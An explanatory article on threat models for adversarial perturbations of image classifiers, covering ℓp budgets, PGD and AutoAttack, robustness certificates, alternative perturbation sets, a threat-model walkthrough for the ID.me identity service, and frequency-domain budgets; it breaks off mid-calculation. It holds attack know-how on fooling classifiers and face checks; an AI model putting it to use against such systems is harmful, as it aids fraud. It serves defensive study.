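# Threat models for adversarial image perturbations and what robustness certificates guarantee

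## Adversarial perturbations, budgets and certificates

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the picture chosen to make that label wrong. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in 2013. The change can be too small for people to see. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made Inception v3, a large photo classifier, mislabel pictures by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which the human eye cannot detect.

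Researchers can test whether a classifier withstands such changes by attacking it and counting how often it fails. They can also try to prove mathematically that no permitted change alters its output, and such a proof is called a certificate. Both methods require a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows about the classifier, and exactly which changes to the input are permitted.

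### The perturbation set and its budget

A network receives an image as a vector of brightness values. A grey image of h × w pixels has hw values, and a colour image has 3hw, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. The values are usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Ordinary image files store 256 levels per value, so one grey level is a step of 1/255 on this scale.

A perturbation δ changes a clean image x into x' = x + δ. The perturbation set contains every image x' that the attacker may substitute for x. In most of the literature, it consists of all valid images x', with values in [0,1], for which the ℓp norm of δ is at most ε, the budget. Researchers use these norms as a rough proxy for whether x' looks the same as x to a person.

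The four common norms measure different things. The last column of the table gives the largest value each norm can take when each channel of each pixel in a 32 × 32 colour image can change by at most 8/255.

| Norm | What it measures | Largest value at 8/255 per value |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | how many values changed | 3,072 |
| ℓ1 | the sum of the absolute changes | 96.4 |
| ℓ2 | the Euclidean length of the change | 1.74 |
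| ℓ∞ | the largest change to any single value | 0.031 (8/255) |

ℓ0 is usually called a norm, though it is not strictly one, and papers differ on what it counts. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values differs, so a budget of one pixel lets the attacker alter all three. For an image with only two values, the ℓ1 set is a diamond centred on x, the ℓ2 set is a disc and the ℓ∞ set is a square.

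The budget of 8/255 in ℓ∞ is the standard one for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes that serves as the field's main test bench. Such an image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. A value at level 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108, and one at level 3 anywhere from 0 to 11. Every value can move the full eight levels in at least one direction without leaving the valid range, so for every image the attacker can reach an ℓ2 change of

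8/255 × √3072 ≈ 0.0314 × 55.4 ≈ 1.74.

An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows changes with an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.74, so an ℓ2 proof would need that radius to cover them all. The usual ℓ2 budget on the same photographs is only 0.5, but it still allows some changes that the ℓ∞ budget forbids. The attacker can use it to change every value by a little over two levels, which both budgets allow, or to change a single value by 127 levels, which only the ℓ2 budget allows. A proof for either budget therefore doesn't cover the other.

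The set is also far too large to check image by image. If every value in the clean image is at least eight levels from both black and white, each can take 17 levels, so the set holds 17 to the power 3,072 images, or roughly 10 to the power 3,780.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defended classifiers, lists a normally trained network that labels 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but 0.00% when an attacker can add perturbations of up to 8/255. Defended networks do better. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) catalogued 98 of them from the leaderboard and found a mean accuracy under attack of 53.44% and a maximum of 75.28%.

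### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attacker succeeds by causing any wrong label, while a targeted attacker needs a particular label, which is harder to get. Most robustness figures, including all those above, are for untargeted attacks.

An attack's success also depends on what the attacker knows about the network. A white-box attacker has the network's full design and parameters and can therefore compute how its output responds to each input value. A black-box attacker lacks these, and either sends images to the model and observes its outputs, or builds a substitute network and tries the images that fool it on the real one. How much weaker a substitute-based attack is depends on how the substitute was trained. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports results for a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist perturbations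 of 8/255. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images and 50.0% under a white-box attack. When the same attack was computed on a separately trained copy, the original network's accuracy fell only to 64.2%, and when the copy had ordinary training, it fell by only about one point.

A white-box attack can be weak even though it uses the model's parameters. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports a defended network whose accuracy stayed at its clean value of 79.28% under a white-box attack but fell to 20.44% under a black-box attack based on random search. The white-box assumption is still the cautious one, because a white-box attacker can also run black-box attacks.

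### Why a failed attack proves little

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random image in the perturbation set and repeatedly changes every pixel value slightly in the direction that increases the network's loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label. If a step leaves the set, PGD replaces the result with the nearest image in the set. After a fixed number of steps, often repeated from several starting points, the attacker checks whether the network's predicted label has changed.

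For an ℓ∞ budget one step is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xᵗ, y)) ),

where L is the loss, y the right label, α the step size and Π the pull back into the set. Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2/255. More steps find more: a single large step left their network at 56.1%, seven small ones at 50.0%, and twenty at 45.8%.

If PGD finds an allowed x' that the model mislabels, that x' proves the model is vulnerable on that image. A failed search doesn't prove robustness, because robustness requires a correct label for every x' in the allowed set, and PGD checks only some of this very large set.

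Defensive distillation, a training method, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then wrote new attacks that succeeded against it on 100% of images. Two years later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on making gradients useless to the attacker, which attackers can get around.

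Croce and Hein identified one way a network can look robust to PGD without being robust. If the network's raw scores are very large, the probability it assigns to its chosen label rounds to exactly 1. The usual loss is then flat to within the computer's precision, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant produces this state without changing any label, so apparent robustness can be unrelated to where the network's decision boundaries lie. On one published defence with 93.52% clean accuracy, their improved PGD left 89.48% of images correctly labelled when it used the usual loss, and 0.00% when it used a loss that ignores the scale of the scores.

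AutoAttack combines four different attacks. In tests on 49 published models, it reduced accuracy below the level reported in the original papers for all but one. The drop exceeded ten points for 13 models, and the accuracy of one handwritten-digit classifier fell from 64.25% to zero. AutoAttack became the standard test, but *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) later presented an automatically assembled package that improved on the best known attack result for 29 of 45 leading defences.

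Attack results may deserve more trust than this record suggests. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around individual images and found that the runs ended at nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attacker relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture has held up well for their own network, whose accuracy under attack was 45.8% in 2017 and 44.04% under Croce and Hein's later package. An attack figure can therefore be close to the true value. But the defences that later collapsed also had respectable attack figures, and there was no way to tell from the figures alone which defences would hold up.

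### What a certificate is

A certificate replaces the search with a proof. Let F(x) be the label the classifier gives to x, and B(x) the perturbation set around x. The classifier is robust at x if

for every x' in B(x), F(x') = F(x),

and a certificate is a proof of that statement for a given x. No attacker appears in it. It makes no difference whether the adversary knows the parameters, or which algorithm somebody invents next year, because the statement covers every image in the set however anyone arrives at it.

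A certificate can be valid even when the classifier's prediction is wrong. A classifier that labels a cat as a dog across the whole perturbation set is robust at that image and can be certified. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports that randomized smoothing, a method that takes a vote over many noisy copies of an image, certified 70.06% of test photographs at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14. Only 56.08% were both certified and correctly classified, so about one photograph in seven had a certificate for a wrong prediction.

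The formula also assumes that the label should stay the same across the set, which is usually right but not always. In a small study, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people CIFAR-10 images that an attacker had altered within a budget of 8/255 to fool their best network. They estimated that the original label no longer fits roughly 10% of attacked images. If that estimate is about right, a classifier certified on every image at that budget would have to ignore some changes that people can see and that would affect how they label the image.

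A certifier is an algorithm that takes x and answers "certified" or "not certified". *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) judges certifiers by two properties, soundness and completeness. A certifier is sound if it never certifies an image at which the classifier is not robust. It is complete if it answers "not certified" only when the set contains an adversarial image. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since even a useless algorithm that always answers "not certified" is sound.

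Most practical certifiers are sound but incomplete because they compute only a lower bound on the classifier's smallest margin over the perturbation set. The margin is the score of the right label minus the highest score of any other label, so the classifier is right across the whole set exactly when the smallest margin is positive. An attacker who evaluates the margin at some x' in the set gets an upper bound on the smallest margin. If the certifier's lower bound is positive, the classifier is proven right across the set. If it is negative, the network may be vulnerable or the bound may be too loose, and an incomplete certifier cannot tell which. Computing the smallest margin exactly would settle every case, but Li, Xie and Li (2020) point out in *SoK* that this problem is NP-complete, and exact methods have had trouble with networks of normal size.

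Li and colleagues also separate deterministic certifiers, which never certify a vulnerable image, from probabilistic ones such as randomized smoothing, which may do so with a small probability fixed in advance, say 0.1%.

The certified radius at x is the largest budget ε for which the method can prove that the label stays the same. It can be reported instead of a result for one fixed ε. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (Modas, 2022) describes the smallest perturbation that changes the label, whose size is the distance from x to the classifier's decision boundary. If the method is sound, the certified radius never exceeds this distance, and it is often much smaller.

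### Two accuracies, one on each side of the truth

True robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly both when clean and at every point of the perturbation set. Users would like to know this figure, but nobody can compute it for large networks, so papers report one of two substitutes.

Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test images that are still correctly labelled after the attacks that somebody tried. It is an upper bound, since a better attack can only lower it, and Mangal and colleagues stress that it therefore depends on the date of the test as well as on the network. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that are both correctly labelled and certified at the stated budget. With a sound certifier it is a lower bound, and a better certifier can raise it without any change to the network. For the same network, test images and budget,

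certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

The upper bound on robust accuracy from attacks is occasionally close to the lower bound from certificates. Croce and Hein attacked a handwritten-digit classifier trained with certification in mind, using an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Its reported accuracy under attack had been 96.38%, but AutoAttack lowered that to 93.96%. The certified accuracy was 93.32%, so the true robust accuracy lies between 93.32% and 93.96%, a range of 0.64 points. No attack within that budget can take the network below 93.32% on those test images.

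Small grey digits are the easy case, and the gap is usually much wider on harder images. Closing it would still leave questions unanswered, because everything so far has taken the perturbation set as given. Someone has to decide whether that set should limit changes to pixels or to something else, such as the frequency content of the image. Once there is a proof for the chosen set, someone still has to work out what the proof implies about the model and about images that haven't been certified. For a hospital or a car maker, the most important question is probably whether the set includes the disturbances that real scanners, cameras and attackers produce.

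## How a threat model is chosen

A threat model should describe a plausible attacker. It has to specify the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes, as well as where the attacker can interfere with the image and whether the changes must go unnoticed. Most research papers cover all of this in one line that gives a norm and a value of ε.

### Goal, knowledge and access

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, sorts attacks by whether the attacker wants to disrupt a service, make a model give wrong outputs, or extract private information about the model or its training data. It also lists six capabilities an attacker may have: control of the training data, the training labels, the model's parameters, its source code or its test inputs, and the ability to send it queries.

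Adversarial perturbations are used in evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters the inputs of a trained model to get wrong outputs. A certificate does not protect against tampering with the training data, because a model trained on tampered data can give the same wrong label across the whole perturbation set.

Gray-box attackers fall between white-box and black-box attackers, and may know the network's design but not its parameters. Black-box attackers who query the model typically need fewer than 1,000 queries with recent methods. If a website bans users after a few rejected uploads, attackers may not get enough queries, so its developers could justify testing against a weaker attacker.

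The point of access determines how precisely the attacker can set pixel values. An attacker who uploads an image file controls every value exactly, but one who can only change the scene has to print, wear or attach something, which the camera then converts to pixel values. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed eyeglass frames that misled face recognition, and black and white stickers that misled a road-sign classifier. Such attacks have to keep working as the viewing distance, angle and lighting change. An attacker can also interfere with the sensor, for example by shining a light into the lens, which changes many pixels but gives little control over any one of them.

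### What the attacker may submit

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, sorted attackers by the inputs they can submit.

| Class | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | a given image, with a change no person can detect | none found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | a given image, changed in any way that keeps its content | a pirated boxing broadcast that has to get past a copyright filter |
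| Non-suspicious input | anything a person would take for a real input | a disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
| Content-constrained input | anything that carries a required payload | email spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | anything | unlocking a stolen phone that checks its owner's face |

The classes differ in whether the attacker has to start from an image that someone else supplied, and in what an observer has to believe. People watching a pirated boxing match are on the attacker's side, so they will tolerate odd cropping or a wide border. A guard at a gate opposes the attacker but has never seen the intruder's undisguised face, so it doesn't matter to him how much the disguise changes it.

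It also matters whether the attacker or the defender commits first. If the attacker commits to a method first, the defender can collect examples of it and train on them. Defence papers generally assume that the defender publishes a model first and that the model has to withstand every attack designed afterwards.

### The charge against defence papers

Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty defence papers used nearly the same rules. Under these rules, the attacker receives a random image from the test data and may add any perturbation whose ℓp norm is at most ε. The closest category in their table is the indistinguishable perturbation, but they could not find a real product for which that restriction made sense. Attackers often benefit from being less noticeable, but if an invisible change fails, they can usually try a visible one or start from another image.

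The example papers cite most often is a stop sign subtly altered to make a self-driving car misread it. An attacker with access to the sign could instead cover it with a bag or knock it down, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works against every model. The car's designers have to handle missing signs anyway, since signs blow over. Similarly, a driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras can buy a clear spray that overexposes photographs of the number plate, and so has little reason to compute a perturbation.

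Gilmer and colleagues also propose a simple check, the test set attack, in which the attacker submits unmodified images until the model gets one wrong. Defences often make this attack easier because they increase errors on clean images. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist perturbations mislabels 12.7% of clean images, while the normally trained network on RobustBench mislabels 5.2%.

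Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagrees with part of this. He argues that the average error rate is the wrong measure for security, and that it matters more whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. Whether to use a defended model then depends on how often attackers are present. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a defended model was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. This seems a better way to frame the choice, but few operators will know how often attackers are present.

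Later evidence from real attackers mostly supports the charge. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages. Among 4,600 images that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 adversarial ones, made by cropping, masking and blurring instead of optimised perturbations. However, the sample would not have included images whose optimised perturbations made the detector confidently wrong.

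### Why ℓp budgets became standard

Gilmer and colleagues write that Goodfellow and the other researchers who popularized ℓp perturbations intended them as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would carry over to harder problems. Evaluation is easy because a change too small to alter what the picture shows leaves its correct label unchanged. A researcher can therefore score a million attacked images automatically, without anyone having to look at them.

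ℓp balls are also easy to compute with. To bring an image back into an ℓ∞ ball, an attack program limits each value to within ε of its original. For an ℓ2 ball, it shortens δ to length ε. Certifiers need a set defined by a formula, and ℓp balls meet that requirement. Once many papers had reported results for the same norm and budget, researchers had a strong reason to use them in new papers.

### Too weak and too strong

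Mangal and colleagues report that these perturbation sets have been criticized both as too weak, because real attackers have no reason to stay inside them, and as too strong, because they give the attacker control of every pixel.

An ℓp budget leaves out many ways to change an image without changing what it shows. If a picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, is shifted sideways by one pixel, a person would hardly notice, but every value changes by the full range, which is the largest ℓ∞ change possible. Gilmer and colleagues tried larger changes on the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which was built to resist ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.3 and which nobody had broken within that budget. Its accuracy fell to 0% when they altered only background pixels at some distance from the pen strokes. They also found errors by drawing a line across the digit at a random angle, which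 took a median of six queries.

Whether an attacker controls every pixel depends on where they have access. Someone who uploads a file does, but usually has no need to keep the change below ε. Someone with a sticker can change only the pixels it covers, but can change those completely. An ℓp ball fits neither attacker well. It best fits someone who can edit the file and must also deceive a person who knows what the original looked like, as may be the case with a tampered medical scan that a doctor will examine.

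Mangal and colleagues accept that real attackers have other options, but defend ℓp robustness as a minimum requirement for models in security-critical use. They argue that a change that does not affect what the picture shows should not alter the label, whoever made it. They also point out that certification methods extend to sets of perturbations other than ℓp balls. For example, a certifier can handle rotations of an image by working with limits on the angle.

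They also argue that nobody can define semantic similarity (whether two pictures show the same thing) in a form that a proof could use. A second neural network could measure similarity, but an attacker might fool it and the classifier at once, and a certificate that relied on it would be unsound.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows that finding a perfect distance measure for images is as hard as classifying them perfectly. A perfect measure would always place images with the same label closer together than images with different labels, so anyone who had it could label a new image correctly by copying the label of the nearest labeled image.

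This is a good reason to keep proving things about ℓp sets, since we have no general formula for similarity to replace them, but a weaker reason to call the resulting model secure. A minimum requirement is harmless only if meeting it doesn't make the model worse in other ways, which depends largely on ε.

### How large ε should be

Researchers usually choose a threat model by convention. Like most papers, *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a study of how training choices affect robustness, takes its values of ε from standard benchmarks. This makes results comparable, but the values contain no information about any particular attacker.

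A visibility test sets the budget by showing observers pairs of clean and altered images and finding the largest ε at which they cannot tell the two apart. This threshold depends on how long observers may look and whether they have a reason to search for differences, as Gilmer and colleagues note. It also depends on the pattern, because two changes with the same ℓ2 norm can look very different. A threshold measured with random noise may therefore not hold for a pattern that an attacker designed.

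*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) calibrated a range of perturbation sizes for each type of attack, rather than a single value. The range starts at the largest size at which a network trained against the attack stays within three points of ordinary accuracy. It ends where such a network falls below 25% accuracy or where the images begin to confuse people. This makes different attacks comparable in difficulty. A security team would still have to decide which sizes a real attacker could use.

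There is also an upper limit, because at some size the change alters what the picture shows. For an image x with label y, Tramèr and colleagues define

ε*(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which people would give x + δ a label other than y.

If ε is above ε*(x), a classifier that gives every image in the set the same label mislabels at least one of them. The following cases all come from their paper, which draws partly on earlier experiments. MNIST is a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted into many classes.

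| Images | Budget | What the change can do |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.3 | gave people a new label in 21% of automated and 26% of hand-made attempts |
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.4 | did so in 37% of automated and 88% of hand-made attempts |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 25/255 | reliably fools people who label the images |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 32/255 | blends one class into another |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 16/255 | gives a cat the look of a shower curtain print |
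| ImageNet | ℓ2, 19 | replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple |

The standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is well below the values in the table, but the small study by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that about one in ten images attacked at that budget no longer fits its original label. ε* also varies from image to image. An attacker can paint over a small object with a change of small ℓ2 norm, so a single budget for a whole dataset will be too large for some images and needlessly small for others.

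An upper limit on ε can be calculated without human observers. If two images with different labels lie within 2ε of each other, their perturbation sets share at least one image, and no classifier can give that image both labels. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, the sets overlap for every pair, since a uniform mid-grey picture is within 0.5 of every valid image. But this check uses only the images in the dataset, and people may label some pictures between them differently.

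### Certified models that ignore visible changes

MNIST is an example of what can go wrong. Its digits are clean, centred and mostly far apart, so researchers could certify classifiers at very large budgets. One such classifier was proven to be at least 87% accurate at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, which lets every pixel move by 102 of the 255 steps between black and white.

Tramèr and colleagues looked for images within that budget that people would read as a different digit. They call these invariance-based adversarial examples because the model's label stays the same when it should change. Their program took a digit, searched the dataset for the closest image of another digit after small rotations and shifts, and used that image to alter the first. One of the researchers also changed digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed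 with unmodified ones.

On the 100 automated examples at 0.4, the certified classifier gave the original MNIST label 96% of the time, roughly as its certificate would suggest, but it agreed with what people saw only 63% of the time. On the 50 hand-made examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would. The proof that the label stays constant was valid, but concluding that the label was correct also required assuming that no change of 0.4 alters the digit.

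Training for robustness had made this fault worse. When automatically generated examples at a budget of 0.4 changed the label people chose, an undefended network gave the new label 51% of the time. Binary-ABS, a defended network with a reported accuracy of 60% under ordinary attacks at that budget, did so 8% of the time. Networks trained against budgets below 0.1 also did worse than the undefended one on these large changes, so a small ε reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already reported the same pattern on MNIST.

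It is less clear how far this applies to photographs. Few classifiers have resisted changes of comparable size there, so the conflict has had less chance to appear. In practice, a larger certified radius is an improvement only up to ε*(x).

### Other perturbation sets

Sparse threat models limit how many values the attacker changes and let each of those change completely. ℓ0 is the usual choice. Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional ℓp Threat Models*, propose a softer version that limits

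|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δ_d|ᵖ, with p between 0 and 1.

With p = ½, turning a black pixel white adds 1 to the total perturbation, a change of a quarter of the range adds 0.5, and a change of a hundredth adds 0.1. Under ℓ0, each of these changes counts as 1. A threat model with p between 0 and 1 could describe a physical attack that replaces some pixels and slightly disturbs others. Levine and Feizi give certificates for this threat model, but they say that such attacks have yet to appear in practice.

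In a patch threat model, the attacker can set every pixel inside one region to any value but cannot change the rest. On a 32 × 32 image, a 5 × 5 patch has 28 × 28 = 784 possible positions. The model describes a sticker much better than an ℓp ball does, although it ignores how lighting and the camera change the sticker's colours.

A defender can also combine several perturbation sets into a union. Certifying a union is simple in principle, because an image needs a certificate for each set. The union can also include coefficient budgets, which limit changes to an image's frequency or wavelet content.

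Learned perceptual distances, of which LPIPS is the best known, replace the norm with a neural network's estimate of how different two images look. Networks trained against attacks within an LPIPS limit also resisted ℓ∞, ℓ2, recolouring and warping attacks. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, point out that the set of images within the LPIPS limit already contains a large part of the sets those other attacks allow, so the result is weak evidence of robustness to attacks that the defender did not foresee.

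They make the distinction exact. Let S(x) be the perturbation set that the defender trained against and T(x) the one that the attacker uses. If T lies inside S, robustness to S is enough. If T is larger, they prove a bound on the expected worst-case loss,

loss over T ≤ loss over S + ρ · σ · V(T).

Here V(T) is the average, over images x, of the largest distance between the network's internal features for any two images in T(x). The constants ρ and σ limit how fast the loss and the network's final stage can change as their inputs change. The defender doesn't know T, so cannot compute V(T). Dai and colleagues must assume a link between S and T to replace V(T) with a quantity computed from S. Without some such link, robustness to S implies nothing about the rest of T. In practice, adding a penalty on variation over S to LPIPS training still improved accuracy against LPIPS-based attacks by 21%.

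### Attacks that the defender did not foresee

Another approach is to keep some attacks out of training and test on them. Kang and colleagues built a set of six: an ℓ1 attack, a warping attack, artificial fog, artificial snow, a striped noise texture and an attack on JPEG coefficients. The attacker optimises each distortion against the network, for instance by choosing the intensity and direction of the snowflakes that do the most harm. To score a network on one attack, they add up its accuracy at six sizes of distortion, divide by the sum of the best accuracies achieved by training against that attack, and multiply by 100.

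They trained 48 networks on a 100-class portion of ImageNet. The table shows some of them, with ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets both given on the 0–255 pixel scale.

| Trained against | Clean accuracy (%) | Score, ℓ∞ attack | Mean score, six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
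| ℓ∞, 8 and ℓ2, 2,400 | 76.5 | 80.0 | 50.8 |

These results support both sides of the dispute over ℓp budgets. Training against small ℓ∞ changes tripled the score on attacks of other kinds, which fits the view of Mangal and colleagues that ℓp robustness is a base to build on. But when the training budget rose from 4 to 16 levels, the ℓ∞ score rose by 17 points while the score on held-out attacks fell by almost five. Someone who ran only the ℓ∞ test would have picked the worse network. Training on a union of two norms took twice the computation of ℓ2 training and gained almost nothing.

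AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image alterations and uses no attacks, also raised a standard network's mean score, from 13.2 to 23.2, and slightly increased clean accuracy. ℓ2 training achieved a much higher mean score, but at that budget it lowered clean accuracy by ten points.

More recent work uses a wider range of tests. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* tests networks trained only against ℓ∞ perturbations on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks and on common, non-adversarial disturbances, using 23 types of perturbation and six datasets. The perturbations are all synthetic, so even a good result would not show how well the networks perform with real attackers and cameras. The tests also cannot give a guarantee, because they sample only the attacks that their designers thought of, just as AutoAttack samples only some of the images in an ℓ∞ set.

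### A procedure, applied to ID.me

ID.me is a face recognition service that several US state workforce agencies used to check the identity of people claiming benefits. Vassilev and colleagues report that in the second half of 2020, ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes, and pictures or videos of other people. Federal prosecutors later said that a New Jersey man had used wigs to get fake driver's licences past the service as part of a $2.5 million fraud. A practitioner could write a threat model for such a service as follows.

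1. Start with the loss. The attacker wants a payment in a false name. If he has to match a real person's photograph, he needs a targeted error from the face model. If he has forged a licence that shows his own face, the match is genuine and a more robust face model won't help. The document check has to catch him.

2. List the cheap attacks and test those first. Here the record supplies them: masks, wigs, replayed videos and deepfakes. An optimised perturbation matters only once it is easier or more reliable than these.

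3. Establish the point of access. A mask or wig changes the scene. A deepfake that replaces the camera's video stream gives the attacker every pixel. These need separate threat models, and the second one disappears if the operator can make sure that the video comes from a real camera.

4. Decide who is watching. If a member of staff reviews the video, the input has to look like a real applicant, which makes it a non-suspicious input. If nobody does, it is unconstrained. In either case the attacker chooses his own starting image, so a test that adds small perturbations to random photographs of honest users covers only a small part of the problem.

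5. Decide what the attacker knows. An outsider may learn only whether the check accepted him, and the operator can limit the number of attempts. White-box tests are still worth running as a cautious estimate.

6. Write down the sets and their sizes. For the scene, the attacker might have full control over the hair and the area around the eyes, across a range of angles and lighting. For the video stream, an ℓp budget can serve as a minimum test. Its ε should stay below the size at which reviewers would say that the altered face belongs to someone else.

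7. Measure what the defence costs honest people. Gilmer and colleagues ask anyone whose defence lowers ordinary accuracy to explain why the application can tolerate it, and here each additional false rejection may delay somebody's unemployment benefit. Keep a few types of attack out of training for the final test, and replace them when the fraud team sees something new.

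## What a change in frequency or wavelet coefficients does to pixels

Some threat models limit how much an attacker may change an image's frequency or wavelet coefficients instead of its pixels. Most robustness proofs assume a limit on pixel changes, so applying one to a coefficient attack requires working out how much the attack can change the pixels. The size of that change depends on the norm, the transform and how the software scales it.

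### One coefficient as an image

A transform represents an image with n values as a weighted sum of n fixed patterns, and the coefficients are the weights. Setting one coefficient to 1 and all the others to 0, then applying the inverse transform, produces that coefficient's pattern.

In the Fourier transform, each pattern is a wave of light and dark stripes that crosses the whole image. Its coefficient is a complex number, which records how strong the wave is and where its crests lie. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) uses only real numbers. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, define it for a row of N pixels. Pattern number k has the value

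λₖ · cos( (2m + 1)kπ / 2N )

at pixel m, counting from 0, where λ₀ = √(1/N) and λₖ = √(2/N) for every other k. For an image, each pattern is the product of a horizontal and a vertical one. The first is uniform, and engineers call its coefficient the DC coefficient. The last looks like a fine chequerboard. JPEG applies the DCT to blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, so one coefficient affects only 64 of them.

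Wavelet patterns are local and come in several sizes. The simplest are those of the Haar transform, which works on blocks of 2 × 2 pixels. Let p and q be the top two values of a block and r and s the bottom two. Kalmykov, Dibo and colleagues (2025), in *T-MLA*, give these formulas:

| Coefficient | Formula | Pattern in the block |
|---|---|---|
| LL | ½(p + q + r + s) | uniform |
| LH | ½(p − q + r − s) | left column light, right column dark |
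| HL | ½(p + q − r − s) | top row light, bottom row dark |
| HH | ½(p − q − r + s) | one diagonal light, the other dark |

The LL values form a smaller version of the image, and the next level applies the same step to them. A pattern at level j covers a square of 2ʲ × 2ʲ pixels, with the value +2⁻ʲ or −2⁻ʲ at each pixel. Coefficients with the same level and orientation form a subband, so a three-level transform has nine subbands of detail and one of averages.

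### ℓ2 budgets carry over exactly

Write the patterns as the rows of a matrix W, so that Wx is the list of coefficients of the image x. If every pattern has length 1 and any two are perpendicular, W is orthonormal, WWᵀ is the identity, and Wᵀ undoes the transform. An attacker who adds c to the coefficients produces

x' = Wᵀ(Wx + c) = x + Wᵀc,

so the pixel change is δ = Wᵀc. Its squared length is

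‖δ‖₂² = cᵀWWᵀc = cᵀc = ‖c‖₂².

For any orthonormal transform, the pixel change has exactly the same ℓ2 length as the coefficient change (Parseval's identity). A proof that covers all pixel changes of ℓ2 length up to 0.5 therefore also covers all coefficient changes of length up to 0.5. Kulkarni and Vidakovic (2026), in *Composite Wavelet Matrix–Based Transforms and Applications*, give the same derivation and show that products of orthonormal transforms keep this property. They also prove that Gaussian noise has the same distribution before and after such a transform, so randomized smoothing with equal noise on every value works the same way on coefficients as on pixels.

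*Adversarial Attacks with Time-Scale Representations* (Santamaria-Pang, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) states a theorem that every pixel budget has a matching budget on wavelet details, but doesn't give the size of the matching budget. For ℓ2, the two budgets are equal by the identity.

Changes of equal length in coefficients have equal length in pixels, whatever their frequency. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020) prove in *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* that the ℓ1 size of a pixel change is at least as large as the resulting change in the image's zero-frequency Fourier coefficient. They conclude that attackers who want a small change should avoid low frequencies. But the same lower bound holds for every frequency, because each Fourier coefficient is a sum of pixel values multiplied by numbers of magnitude 1. For example, adding 1 to every pixel (the lowest frequency) has the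 same ℓ1 size as alternately adding and subtracting 1 (the highest).

In *FABLE*, an attack on weather-forecasting models, Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025) prove that changing the high-frequency coefficients keeps the input closer to the original than changing the low-frequency ones. Their theorem assumes that the high-frequency change has the smaller ℓ2 norm, so the conclusion follows immediately from Parseval's identity. High-frequency changes may well be harder to see, but the ℓ2 norm doesn't measure visibility.

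### ℓ∞ budgets do not

A single Haar block shows the problem. If its four pixels have grey levels p = 120, q = 124, r = 116 and s = 140, the formulas give LL = 250, LH = −14, HL = −6 and HH = 10. The squared pixel values and the squared coefficients both add up to 62,832, as expected.

Now let the attacker add 8 to each coefficient, which gives 258, −6, 2 and 18. The inverse transform uses the same signs and the same factor ½:

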